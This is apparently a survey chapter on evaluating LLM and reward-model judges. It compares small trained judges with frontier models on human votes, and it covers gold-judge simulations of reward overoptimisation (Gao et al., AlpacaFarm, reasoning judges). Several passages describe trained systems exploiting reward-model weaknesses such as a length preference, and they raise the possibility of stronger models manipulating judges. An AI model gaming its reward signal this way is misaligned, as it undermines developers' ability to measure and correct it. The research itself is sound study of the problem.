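Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average score from nine people. LLaMA-3-8B's scores were 23 points too high on average.

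Disagreement among the people can't explain this, since their scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average. The answers came from a very weak model, GPT-2, and both judges are small and old, so the correlations are not a guide to current frontier judges. But high repeatability can hide errors in newer models too. A judge that always picks the first answer gives perfectly repeatable verdicts as long as the order stays the same. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 8B had both the highest repeat reliability, 0.992, and the strongest position bias.

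## Small judges and language-model judges tested on the same human choices

Three studies tested small judges and LLM judges on the same comparisons. Their results seem to conflict, largely because the tests differed in how closely they resembled the small judges' training data. Huang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that trained judges could not generally replace GPT-4. That same year, a reward model with 8 billion parameters came within about three percentage points of GPT-4o on public votes from Chatbot Arena. In 2026, a judge of the same size, trained on the human choices in *LLMAdBench*, predicted held-out choices better than eight frontier models did.

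### Four trained judges on one another's tests

Huang and colleagues ran each of four published judges on the test sets that came with the other three. People had labelled the PandaLM and Auto-J test sets, but GPT-4 had labelled the JudgeLM and Prometheus sets, so a high score on those two shows only that a judge agrees with GPT-4.

| Judge | PandaLM set, human labels (%) | Auto-J set, human labels (%) | JudgeLM set, GPT-4 labels (%) | Prometheus set, GPT-4 scores (correlation) |
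|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 69.0 | 40.0 | 66.4 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 72.2 | 53.6 | 77.8 | 0.61 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 68.2 | 45.3 | 82.4 | 0.40 |
| Prometheus-13B | 45.3 | 47.8 | 54.2 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 72.6 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 75.8 | 56.9 | 84.2 | 0.74 |

Only figures in the same column are comparable. Prometheus grades one answer at a time, so for the three pairwise sets it graded both answers, and the one with the higher grade counted as its choice.

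On its own test set, each trained judge came fairly close to GPT-4 or beat it. Measured against human labels, PandaLM trailed GPT-4 by 6.8 points and Auto-J by 3.3. Measured against GPT-4's labels, JudgeLM trailed by only 1.8 and Prometheus was well ahead. That lead doesn't make Prometheus a better judge than GPT-4. Prometheus was published in October 2023, so its labels must have come from an older GPT-4 than the one in the table. It learned to score like the older version, and the newer version wouldn't necessarily give the same scores.

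Auto-J predicted the human labels in PandaLM's test set better than PandaLM itself did. Auto-J's starting model may have mattered as much as its human training labels. When Huang and colleagues trained a new judge on PandaLM's data, starting from Vicuna-7B instead of LLaMA-7B, it reached 72.4%.

Changing the task format could hurt a judge's performance more than changing the data. When Prometheus chose directly between two answers, it matched only 29.0% of the labels in PandaLM's set. PandaLM and JudgeLM, which were trained to compare pairs, did poorly at grading single answers. All four judges were trained on single exchanges, and they scored between 48.7% and 55.2% on MT-Bench's two-part conversations, while GPT-4 scored 66.9%.

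The trained judges also made little use of new instructions. Adding a few example judgments to JudgeLM's prompt cut its accuracy on the PandaLM set from 68.2% to 41.1%. Examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy, from 75.8% to 64.9%, but GPT-4 improved slightly when it reasoned before giving its verdict. When prompted to reason first, JudgeLM and PandaLM still answered in the output format they had learned.

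The results were similar when the judges were tested on a specific criterion instead of general quality. On a test of whether answers to questions contained made-up facts, GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time, Auto-J 58.3% and Prometheus 47.9%. Rewriting the prompt to ask about factual errors didn't help either small judge, and Huang and colleagues concluded that both had lost the general ability to follow instructions. That seems too strong for Auto-J, because a prompt that asked about safety raised its accuracy on a safety benchmark from 71.8% to 86.9%.

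### What the small judges had learned

LLMBar has one set of ordinary answer pairs and four adversarial sets, in which the wrong answer may be attractive because it is longer or more fluent. Its labels record which answer followed the instruction, so it tests a judge's ability to detect errors more than its taste.

On the ordinary pairs, the four trained judges scored between 53% and 70%, and GPT-4 scored 93.5%. On the adversarial sets, GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. No trained judge reached 50% on any of these sets, and PandaLM fell to 16.5% on one. A judge that sometimes declares a tie can score below 50% without favoring the wrong answers, but 13 of the trained judges' 16 results were below the 33% expected from guessing among three verdicts, so the judges evidently favored wrong answers that looked attractive.

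This suggests that some of the judges' success on their own test sets came from features such as fluency and length, which may predict the label in one dataset but not in another. It doesn't necessarily mean that the judges predict votes badly, because people also vote for attractive wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues then tested how much a trained judge benefits from being built on a large language model. They trained three new judges on each of the four datasets. Two started from Vicuna-7B, one writing its verdict as text and the other using a simple classification layer. The third started from DeBERTa, an encoder about one-twentieth of the size. On PandaLM's human-labelled set, the DeBERTa judge scored 72.3% and the text-writing Vicuna judge scored 72.4%. On JudgeLM's set, they scored 81.3% and 82.4%.

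DeBERTa did much worse on Auto-J's set (31.7% against 47.6%), probably because many of the texts exceeded its limit of 512 tokens. On PandaLM's set, it also had a weakness that shows up in F1 but not in accuracy. F1 combines the share of a verdict's cases that a judge finds with how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict. DeBERTa's F1 was 51.8 and the Vicuna judge's was 60.8, so DeBERTa was probably weaker on the less common verdicts, such as ties.

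The three new judges gave very similar verdicts. On JudgeLM's test set, their F1 agreement with one another was between 82.7 and 84.5, but their agreement with GPT-4 was only 64.3 to 65.0. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that training on one task turns a language model into a classifier for that dataset. The agreement alone is weaker evidence than the LLMBar and format results, since judges that learn the same labels well ought to agree. But it does mean that three small judges trained on the same data don't provide three independent opinions, even if their designs have little in common.

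### Sending the uncertain half to GPT-4

Huang and colleagues still see a use for trained judges. Their scheme, CascadedEval, uses the small judge for comparisons where its confidence is high and GPT-4 for the rest.

The scheme measures confidence by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible outputs. Two verdicts with probabilities of 95% and 5% give an entropy of 0.20, while 55% and 45% give 0.69, almost the maximum for two options. Huang and colleagues average the entropy over every token the judge writes and subtract the entropy of the same model before judge training, so that the result reflects what the training added. They send GPT-4 the half of the comparisons with the least confident verdicts.

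| Judge | Safety benchmark (%) | JudgeLM set (%) | PandaLM set (%) | Auto-J set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM alone | 82.8 | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 |
| JudgeLM, uncertain half to GPT-4 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 75.1 | 54.1 |
| Auto-J alone | 72.8 | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 |
| Auto-J, uncertain half to GPT-4 | 93.9 | 81.1 | 76.3 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4 alone | 98.8 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 |

Both combinations came close to GPT-4's accuracy with half as many GPT-4 calls, and sometimes did slightly better than GPT-4 alone. On the PandaLM set, JudgeLM was right on 79.8% of the half it was most confident about, which implies about 57% on the other half. The combined results imply that GPT-4 was right on about 81% of the confident half and 70% of the uncertain half. The combination worked because GPT-4 added about 14 points on the uncertain half and would have added almost nothing on the confident one.

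The scheme depends on identifying when the small judge is likely to be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested it on the four sets in the table but not on LLMBar, where a judge could misjudge a fluent answer with high confidence. The half-and-half split is just a convenient choice. In their tests, accuracy rose and then fell slightly as GPT-4's share grew, so finding the best share requires labelled examples from the task.

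### Sixteen thousand public votes

Huang and colleagues mostly used the judges' own test sets. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, instead used votes from Chatbot Arena. In their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, 6,120 people made 16,038 comparisons between answers from 20 strong models. The prompts cover 121 languages, and just over half are in English. The agreement figures below exclude ties.

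| Judge | Agreement with votes (%) | Rank correlation over 20 systems | Agreement where the shorter answer won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7 | 0.96 | 52.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3 | 0.97 | 52.3 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 0.93 | 55.8 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 0.91 | 54.0 |
| Always the longer answer | 59.8 | 0.34 | 6.1 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3 | 0.86 | 62.7 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 57.2 | 0.54 | 47.9 |
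| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 0.95 | 54.5 |

The LLM judges were slightly ahead. Athene-RM-8B trailed GPT-4o by 3.1 points, but changing the prompt could make a larger difference. GPT-4o-mini agreed with 66.5% of votes under one published prompt and 62.8% under another, and the lower score would have put it below Athene-RM-8B.

A rule that always picks the longer answer matched 59.8% of votes. GPT-4o did only about eight points better, and three of the reward models in the table did worse than the rule. Reports of a judge's agreement with people should include this baseline, because 60% can look respectable to readers who don't know that length alone produces it.

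When voters preferred the shorter answer, GPT-4o's agreement dropped to 52.7%, close to chance. This is a harsh test because the votes themselves determine which pairs are in the subset. If people usually like longer answers, a good predictor should favor them when it is unsure, and it will then get more of these pairs wrong. A judge that always picked the shorter answer would get every pair here right but be useless overall. The subset still matters to a developer who wants concise answers, because the judge will be least reliable when people prefer the shorter one. Nemotron, which did worse than the longer-answer rule overall, was the best judge on this subset.

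### Why a judge can rank well and choose badly

The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model matched fewer human votes than the longer-answer rule, but it ranked the 20 systems almost as people did. The longer-answer rule ranked them very poorly.

Suppose people prefer system X's answer to system Y's in 56 of 100 comparisons. A judge that detects X's style and always picks X matches 56 of the human choices and ranks the systems correctly, even if it can't distinguish good individual answers from bad ones.

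Now suppose that Y's answer is longer in 70 of the 100 comparisons. People pick X in 23 of the 30 cases where X's answer is longer and in 33 of the 70 where it is shorter, so they prefer X in 56 cases overall. A judge that always picks the longer answer matches 60 of their votes, 23 for X and 37 for Y. It has the higher agreement, but it wrongly ranks Y above X, with a 70% win rate for Y.

The Skywork model's figures are consistent with a judge that detects general differences between systems but assesses individual answers poorly. Detecting general differences is useful for a leaderboard, but not for best-of-n sampling, which compares answers from a single system.

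Frick and colleagues tested this with nine training runs that differed only in the reward model used. In each run, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. They then used DPO to train the language model to favour the highest-scoring answer over another chosen at random from the ranking. The nine trained models went onto Chatbot Arena in September 2024, where they and three untrained models received 12,190 votes in six days.

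| Reward model used in training | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 |
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about ten points. The best score was 38 points above the original model's, which means an expected win rate of about 55% against it. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, Nemotron-4-340B, produced no improvement.

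A reward model's agreement with individual votes best predicted how well the trained model did, with a correlation of about 0.77. How well the reward model ranked systems had almost no relation to the outcome, as the example would suggest, since all 16 answers to a prompt came from the same system. A reward model's score in its weakest categories, such as maths or coding, also predicted the outcome better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that training exploits whatever weakness the reward model has.

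However, the correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine runs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Two of the reward models agreed with votes almost equally often, 62.4% for Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B and 62.1% for InternLM2-7B, but the models trained with them ended 28 points apart. All nine runs also used the same starting model and training method.

### Newer reward models on public votes

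Small reward models have improved a lot since then. On the same Arena votes, the Qwen3-based models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* scored 65.3% with 0.6 billion parameters, 67.6% with 1.7 billion and 70.6% with 8 billion. The 1.7-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o. An 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama 3.1 reached 77.3%, and an experimental one reached 79.8%.

The Llama results may be slightly inflated, because Frick and colleagues had already published the votes, warning that they could leak into training data, and the Skywork team drew its pairs from public sources. But leakage wouldn't easily explain why the Qwen3 version gained so much less from the same pairs, so a difference between the starting models is also a plausible explanation. A test on fresh votes would settle the question. GPT-4o is also long out of date, so these figures don't show how a small judge would compare with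 a current frontier model.

Reward models still differ widely in how well they predict human choices. *DualEval* (2026), a method for combining several kinds of model evaluation, uses reward models as stand-ins for voters. It tested two of them on 891 public votes with a clear winner. A proprietary model predicted about 75% of the winners and a public one about 62%. The proprietary model led by about 17 points on both maths (87.5% against 70.8%) and coding (73.9% against 57.3%), but by only six on a mixed category (71.5% against 65.5%).

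A judge that agrees well with people on average can also fail on part of the population. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agrees with 62.4% of all the votes in Frick and colleagues' benchmark, but with only 43.3% of the Chinese ones, according to *Open Rubric System* (2026), which proposes judging answers by criteria written for each comparison. The paper also reports results on two new test sets labeled by people, where the same reward model scored 59.1% on question answering and 29.7% on writing. InternLM2-20B agrees with slightly fewer of the votes overall, but it agreed with 69.4% of the Chinese votes and scored 60.3% on writing. Choosing between the two by overall agreement would therefore have meant picking the wrong one for Chinese users.

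Correctness benchmarks are an even less reliable guide to human votes. LDL-Reward-Gemma scores 95.0% on the original RewardBench and GPT-4o scores 86.7%, but GPT-4o predicts the Arena votes better. The Skywork team found that as reward models' RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to more than 90%, their results elsewhere did not consistently improve. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the apparent progress came partly from repeating similar models.

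*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. On most of them, a judge has to find the one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The labels come from checks such as majority voting on maths answers and programs that verify that answers obeyed a constraint, rather than human preference votes. The Llama-based Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1%, ahead of two LLM judges that were current at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5%).

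The average doesn't show that each model was much better at one kind of task. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% on maths, against the small model's 77.6%. The small model scored 98.4% at telling on-topic answers from subtly off-topic ones, against Gemini's 80.5%.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models work in use. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a 0.87 correlation with the quality of the answers each model selected from 16 drafts. The scores were much less predictive of results in reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly writes answers and adjusts itself to earn higher scores from the reward model. In 17 training runs, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% led to similar results. Some high-scoring reward models did badly when they were built on a different base model from the model being trained. Malik and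 colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading that reward model.

### A small judge trained for one question

*LLMAdBench* is the clearest case of a small judge beating frontier models on human choices. It tests judgments about where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. The developers took 258 conversations and placed the same ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Annotators compared every pair of positions, once with the ad labelled as sponsored and once unlabelled. For each pair they answered six questions, including which version read more naturally, which ad was easier to notice and which version they preferred overall. They could choose either version or a tie, and made 18,576 judgments in total.

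The developers trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 80% of the conversations and tested it on the rest. The frontier models received instructions but no examples.

| Judge | Ad labelled (%) | Ad unlabelled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9 | 50.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.0 | 46.2 |
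| Majority vote of eight frontier models | 47.9 | 50.4 |

Guessing among the three possible answers would score 33%. Qwen3-8B scored below all eight frontier models before training, but afterward it beat the best of them by 2.4 points with labels and 5.4 points without. Both leads are statistically significant. Most of the improvement came in the first two passes through the training data, on a single graphics processor.

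The small trained judge's whole lead over GPT-5.4 comes from predicting when these annotators would see no difference. Judging from the published breakdown by answer, annotators called a tie on about a fifth of the labelled test items and a sixth of the unlabelled ones. GPT-5.4 almost never predicted a tie and identified fewer than 4% of these cases. The trained judge identified 20.5% of them with labels and 52.5% without. On the unlabelled items where annotators did pick a side, GPT-5.4 identified the right winner about 60% of the time and the trained judge about 56%. With labels, the two were nearly level, at 59% and 58%. Predicting ties reflects real knowledge of the target population, but it is of little use to someone who only needs winners. Against the other seven frontier models, the trained judge was also better at identifying winners.

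The average also combines different kinds of questions. Training helped most on the question of which unlabelled ad was easier to notice, raising accuracy from 32.1% to 70.3%. On overall preference, the trained judge scored 59.1% when the ads were unlabelled, compared with 55.3% for the best frontier model. When the ads were labelled, GPT-5.4 scored 55.1% and the trained judge 53.6%.

When the two versions swapped places, the eight frontier models gave inconsistent verdicts in 31.4% of cases on average. The rate was 24.4% for Grok 4.1, the most consistent model, and about 44% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It depended as much on the question as on the model. GPT-5.4 was inconsistent in 13.1% of cases when judging overall preference for labelled ads, but in 51.6% when judging which ad people would be more likely to click.

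A majority vote of the eight models scored about the same as the best single model, because a vote cancels only the errors that judges don't share. Frick and colleagues' combination of LLM judges also gained little, scoring 68.6% compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o alone.

Seven of the eight frontier models made the same error about unlabelled ads. People preferred the ad late in the answer rather than after it, by odds of about 1.25 to 1. The seven models preferred it after the answer, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so by odds of about 3.9 to 1. These odds are estimates from a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties. A company that relied on these seven judges would put its unlabelled ads after the answer, where people liked them less.

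When ads were labelled, people preferred the end to the late position by about 1.4 to 1. All eight models ranked the positions in the same order as people did, but Claude Opus 4.6's odds were about 17 to 1. Such exaggeration doesn't necessarily reduce a judge's agreement with people, but it makes the judge's win rates useless for estimating how many people prefer each position.

LLM judges also shared a preference on DSArena. Users chose the report with more pages 11.3 percentage points more often than the three judges did on average, while the judges' explanations focused on validation, consistent numbers and statistical support. Sun and colleagues gave the judges the same kind of choice as the users, so the judges seem to have applied a reviewer's standards rather than a client's.

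The *LLMAdBench* comparison favours the small judge in several ways. The test conversations were new to it, but the annotators, questions and method of inserting ads were the same as in its training data. The frontier models had no examples to learn from, and their prompt told them not to reason step by step. The result therefore doesn't show that a small model would still win if GPT-5.4 received the same training or even a few dozen examples. The annotators were also a narrow group of students and researchers at universities in three countries, and the paper gives their number as 12 in one place and about 30 in another.

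### Narrow and broad use

The evidence supports using a small judge for one stable task, provided that it can train on votes from the people whose preferences matter and that its format stays the same. It favors a strong LLM judge as the safer default when prompts vary or criteria change. *LLMAdBench* is an example of the first situation, with a training set of roughly 7,400 judgments for each labelling condition. Huang and colleagues created the second situation by moving judges to tasks and formats they had not trained on.

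A small judge is narrow mainly because of its training data. Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o on votes about all kinds of prompts because it had been trained on millions of varied pairs, while Prometheus, with 13 billion parameters, could hardly compare two answers. A reward model with broad training is therefore a reasonable alternative to an LLM judge, especially for jobs such as best-of-n that need many scores. The weakest option is a small judge that someone else trained for a different task, because it has neither a general model's breadth nor any training on the preferences of the population in question.

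The test should match the judge's task as well as the population. If the judge will label single comparisons or choose among drafts from one system, the useful figure is its agreement with people on pairs of answers from that system, compared with the baseline of always picking the longer answer. If it will rank systems on a leaderboard, the useful figure is how well it orders systems that are as close in quality as those on the leaderboard. Either figure no longer applies once the task changes. If the company behind an ad-placement judge introduced picture ads, or began serving users who had never voted, the 55.8% would no longer describe its judge, and GPT-5.4 might well be the better choice until the company collected new votes.

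## Treating a judge's verdicts as the truth in an analysis or experiment

When a judge serves as the preference oracle in a simulation, its verdicts can't be wrong, because they define the truth there. The simulation doesn't show whether the methods being compared would behave the same way with people.

When a researcher uses a judge's verdicts to study what people like, the judge's errors become part of the result. A researcher who labels 100,000 comparisons with a judge and reports that readers prefer answers with headings has only measured how often the judge picks those answers. Readers may or may not have the same preference, and the judge's overall rate of agreement with them doesn't show whether they do.

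### How a judge with 60% agreement can mislead

Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time. A judge that always picks the longer answer then agrees with 60% of their votes, which is about how often this rule agrees with real votes from Chatbot Arena. An analyst who sees only the judge's labels will find that the longer answer always wins, so length appears to decide everything, even though people chose the longer answer only 1.5 times as often as the shorter one.

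A judge's bias toward longer answers also distorts results for any feature that tends to occur in them. Suppose that in each of 1,000 comparisons, exactly one answer contains a worked example, and that this answer is the longer one in 800 of them. People pick the answer with the example in 450 of those 800 cases and in 50 of the other 200. They therefore choose the longer answer 600 times and the answer with the example 500 times, so overall they don't favour worked examples. A judge that always picks the longer answer would give worked examples a win rate of 80%.

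More labels from the same judge would only make the false result look more precise. Controlling for length wouldn't help either, because length already explains every label, so there is no variation left to estimate the effect of examples from.

Averaging a judge's probabilities is more accurate than counting its winners. A judge that gives the longer answer a 60% chance of winning every comparison gets the effect of length right. Its average win rate for worked examples would be 56% (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), which is much closer to the truth but still wrong, because its probabilities don't depend on whether an answer contains examples.

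### The first gold judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the gold judge in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to measure how far a developer can raise a system's score on a reward model before the system's real quality starts to fall. Measuring this with people would have taken a very large number of votes, because the effects are small and the curves need many points.

Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, and defined its scores as the truth. This gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each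 proxy's score, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold judge's scores for its answers.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score went on rising. Two formulas describe the gold score R. Both use the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far the system's answers have moved from those of the original model. With d as the square root of KL,

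best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes how fast quality improves at the start, and β how fast the improvement wears off. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, KL equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of drafts.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. If α is 1 and β is 0.3, the peak comes at d = 1.67, or about 43 drafts, with a gain of 0.83. At 60,000 drafts, d is 3.16 and the gain has fallen to 0.16. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes where ln d = α/β − 1. The formula for the reinforcement learning curve can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

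Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts and then tested it on up to 60,000, so its values beyond 1,000 were real predictions. With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. A larger language model gained less from being optimized against the proxy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller model's.

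Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both vary normally, then each extra point of proxy score brings on average

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold score. With equal variances this is half a point. The gain is smaller than the proxy suggests, but it never turns negative. A fall needs errors that get worse as the answers move away from those the proxy learned from. A proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, for example, and then go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

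The setup leaves out any gap between the gold judge and people, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, so a proxy could track a gold judge better than it would track human voters. They thought their language models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, so the formulas might not hold for stronger ones.

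### What AlpacaFarm simulated

Dubois and colleagues built their simulator, AlpacaFarm, so that researchers could develop training methods cheaply on simulated preferences, then retrain only the methods that did well with human labels. This works only if the simulated ranking of methods matches the one that human labels and human evaluation would produce.

AlpacaFarm built 13 simulated annotators by prompting several OpenAI models with different formats, examples and numbers of comparisons per request. For training labels, it also flipped 25% of the verdicts at random. If the simulated annotators pick answer A with probability q, the flips change this to 0.25 + 0.5q, so a 90% preference becomes 70%. The preferred answer stays the same, but each label carries less information. For evaluation, it used the same 13 annotators without the flips.

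The table shows win rates against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. For methods that learn from preferences, the middle column uses simulated preferences for both training and evaluation, and the last column uses human preferences for both. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning, and expert iteration trains a model on its own best-of-n answers.

| System | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
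|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| 52,000 demonstrations, no preferences | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| 10,000 demonstrations, no preferences | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Extra training on preferred answers | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B, untrained as an assistant | 11.3 | 6.5 |

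The rank correlation is 0.98 across all ten systems but 0.94 among the six that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves. A method developer cares about the comparison among those six.

People and the simulated annotators ranked two pairs of systems in opposite orders. People preferred the model trained on 10,000 demonstrations to the one trained on 52,000, and the simulated annotators preferred the reverse. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so both of these gaps could be chance. People also put PPO 2.2 points ahead of ChatGPT, while the simulation put ChatGPT 14.6 points ahead of PPO. Dubois and colleagues don't count this as a major mistake, since nobody would expect a model with 7 billion parameters to be much better than ChatGPT. They had also told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, which put it at a disadvantage with annotators who liked longer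 answers. Still, a gap of 14.6 points is far outside sampling error. The simulation ranks these methods fairly well but is poor at estimating how far apart they are.

### How a consistent judge hid the decline

A single GPT-4 prompt would have been simpler than the simulated annotators, and it agreed with people about as often. Dubois and colleagues compared three versions of the experiment, with preferences from people, the simulated annotators and the single prompt. In each version, the same source supplied the training labels and the evaluation, apart from the random flips. They then optimised systems harder and harder against the resulting reward models.

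When people judged the answers, win rates rose and then fell. The simulated annotators reproduced this pattern. With the single GPT-4 prompt as judge, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, which contradicts the human result. A developer relying on that prompt would have kept training long after people had started to like the answers less.

The difference seems to come from how much the labels vary. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a single annotation differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the simulated annotators with flips, 0.26 for the same annotators without flips, and 0.10 for the GPT-4 prompt. They hypothesise that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which has more errors for a system to exploit. When they removed parts of the design, overoptimisation was strongest with both the 13 annotators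 and the flips, but it also seemed to occur with the flips alone.

Noisy labels can't be the only cause of overoptimisation, though, because the gold judge used by Gao and colleagues gave perfectly consistent labels and their systems still overoptimised. Most of their proxies were much smaller than the gold judge, and the researchers optimised against them very heavily, so the proxies had other reasons to be inaccurate. The safer reading of AlpacaFarm is that a simulator with too little noise can make training look more robust than it is, and how much more depends on the rest of the setup.

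People then scored models that had learned from each kind of label:

| Training | Win rate with human voters (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55 |
| Best-of-16, human labels | 51 |
| PPO, single GPT-4 prompt | 50 |
| Starting model | 44 |
| PPO, noisy simulated annotators | 43 |

The most realistic simulator produced the worst model. In the simulator's own evaluation, PPO scored ten points above the starting model (46.8% against 36.7%), but people saw no gain. The single GPT-4 prompt was a poor guide to how training with human labels goes, yet a model trained on its labels learned something that people valued. Noise is useful in a simulator because it recreates the difficulty of learning from people, but there is no reason to add that difficulty when the goal is to train a good model from artificial labels.

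This table is informative because humans did the scoring. If the simulated annotators had scored the model trained on their labels, the table would not have shown the 43%. When a developer reports that labels from a small, cheap model train a system as well as human labels do, it is worth checking who scored the finished systems. If another reward model did, the result may only mean that the two models score responses similarly.

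### PairRM in place of GPT-4

Researchers often substitute one judge for another in ordinary evaluations too. DPO needs a winner and a loser in every training pair, so developers usually throw ties away. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested versions of DPO that can learn from ties. For one task, summarising Reddit posts, they measured success by win rate against 256 summaries written by people. Earlier researchers had used GPT-4 to judge this task, but Chen and colleagues used the pairwise encoder PairRM because it was faster and cheaper.

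They first checked the substitute judge against the one it replaced. They took one model before and after DPO training, varied the randomness of its output to get eight systems, and had both judges score them.

| System | GPT-4 (%) | PairRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After DPO, randomness 0 | 50.4 | 55.5 |
| After DPO, 0.25 | 46.9 | 51.6 |
| After DPO, 0.5 | 52.3 | 54.7 |
| After DPO, 0.75 | 40.2 | 40.6 |
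| After DPO, 1.0 | 23.4 | 27.3 |
| Before DPO, 0 | 36.7 | 39.8 |
| Before DPO, 0.5 | 37.5 | 38.7 |
| Before DPO, 1.0 | 22.3 | 23.0 |

The rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring pairs, which gives a rank correlation of 0.95. PairRM's win rates are higher in all eight rows, by 2.7 points on average and by about five for two of the three best systems.

This is decent evidence that PairRM can stand in for GPT-4 on systems like these, but the check involved no people, so it doesn't show that PairRM can stand in for them. GPT-4's estimate of a win rate was off by 11 points in the DPO developers' human check, and the errors from substituting PairRM for GPT-4 and GPT-4 for people could add up or cancel.

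The check also doesn't cover the range of scores in the main experiment. In the table where Chen and colleagues compared the two judges, PairRM's win rates run from 23.0% to 55.5%, but the trained systems in the main experiment all score between 55.9% and 71.5%. These are also the most heavily optimised systems, where a judge's mistakes are most likely to matter.

Their main result on summaries is fairly large by comparison. At one training setting, adding ties lowered the win rate of ordinary DPO from 63.7% to 58.6%, while the two versions designed for ties reached 68.0% and 68.8%. With 256 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about three points. PairRM does seem to rate the summaries from the new versions higher. It is unclear whether readers would too, and a few hundred human votes on the final systems could have answered that.

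### Gold judges for reasoning judges

Two groups used gold judges in 2026 to test whether small judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict are better for training models than those that answer at once. The groups reached opposite conclusions.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores, and also trained the main reasoning judges on its written reasoning. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three chat models with reinforcement learning.

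All the judges that answered without reasoning led to overoptimisation, and larger ones only delayed it. With the main reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising until the end of training. The judges' agreement with the gold judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, did not predict this difference.

| Small judge | Agreement with gold judge | Result of training with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 0.90 | Overoptimisation |
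| 8 billion, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 0.89 | High gold score |
| 4 billion, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | High gold score |
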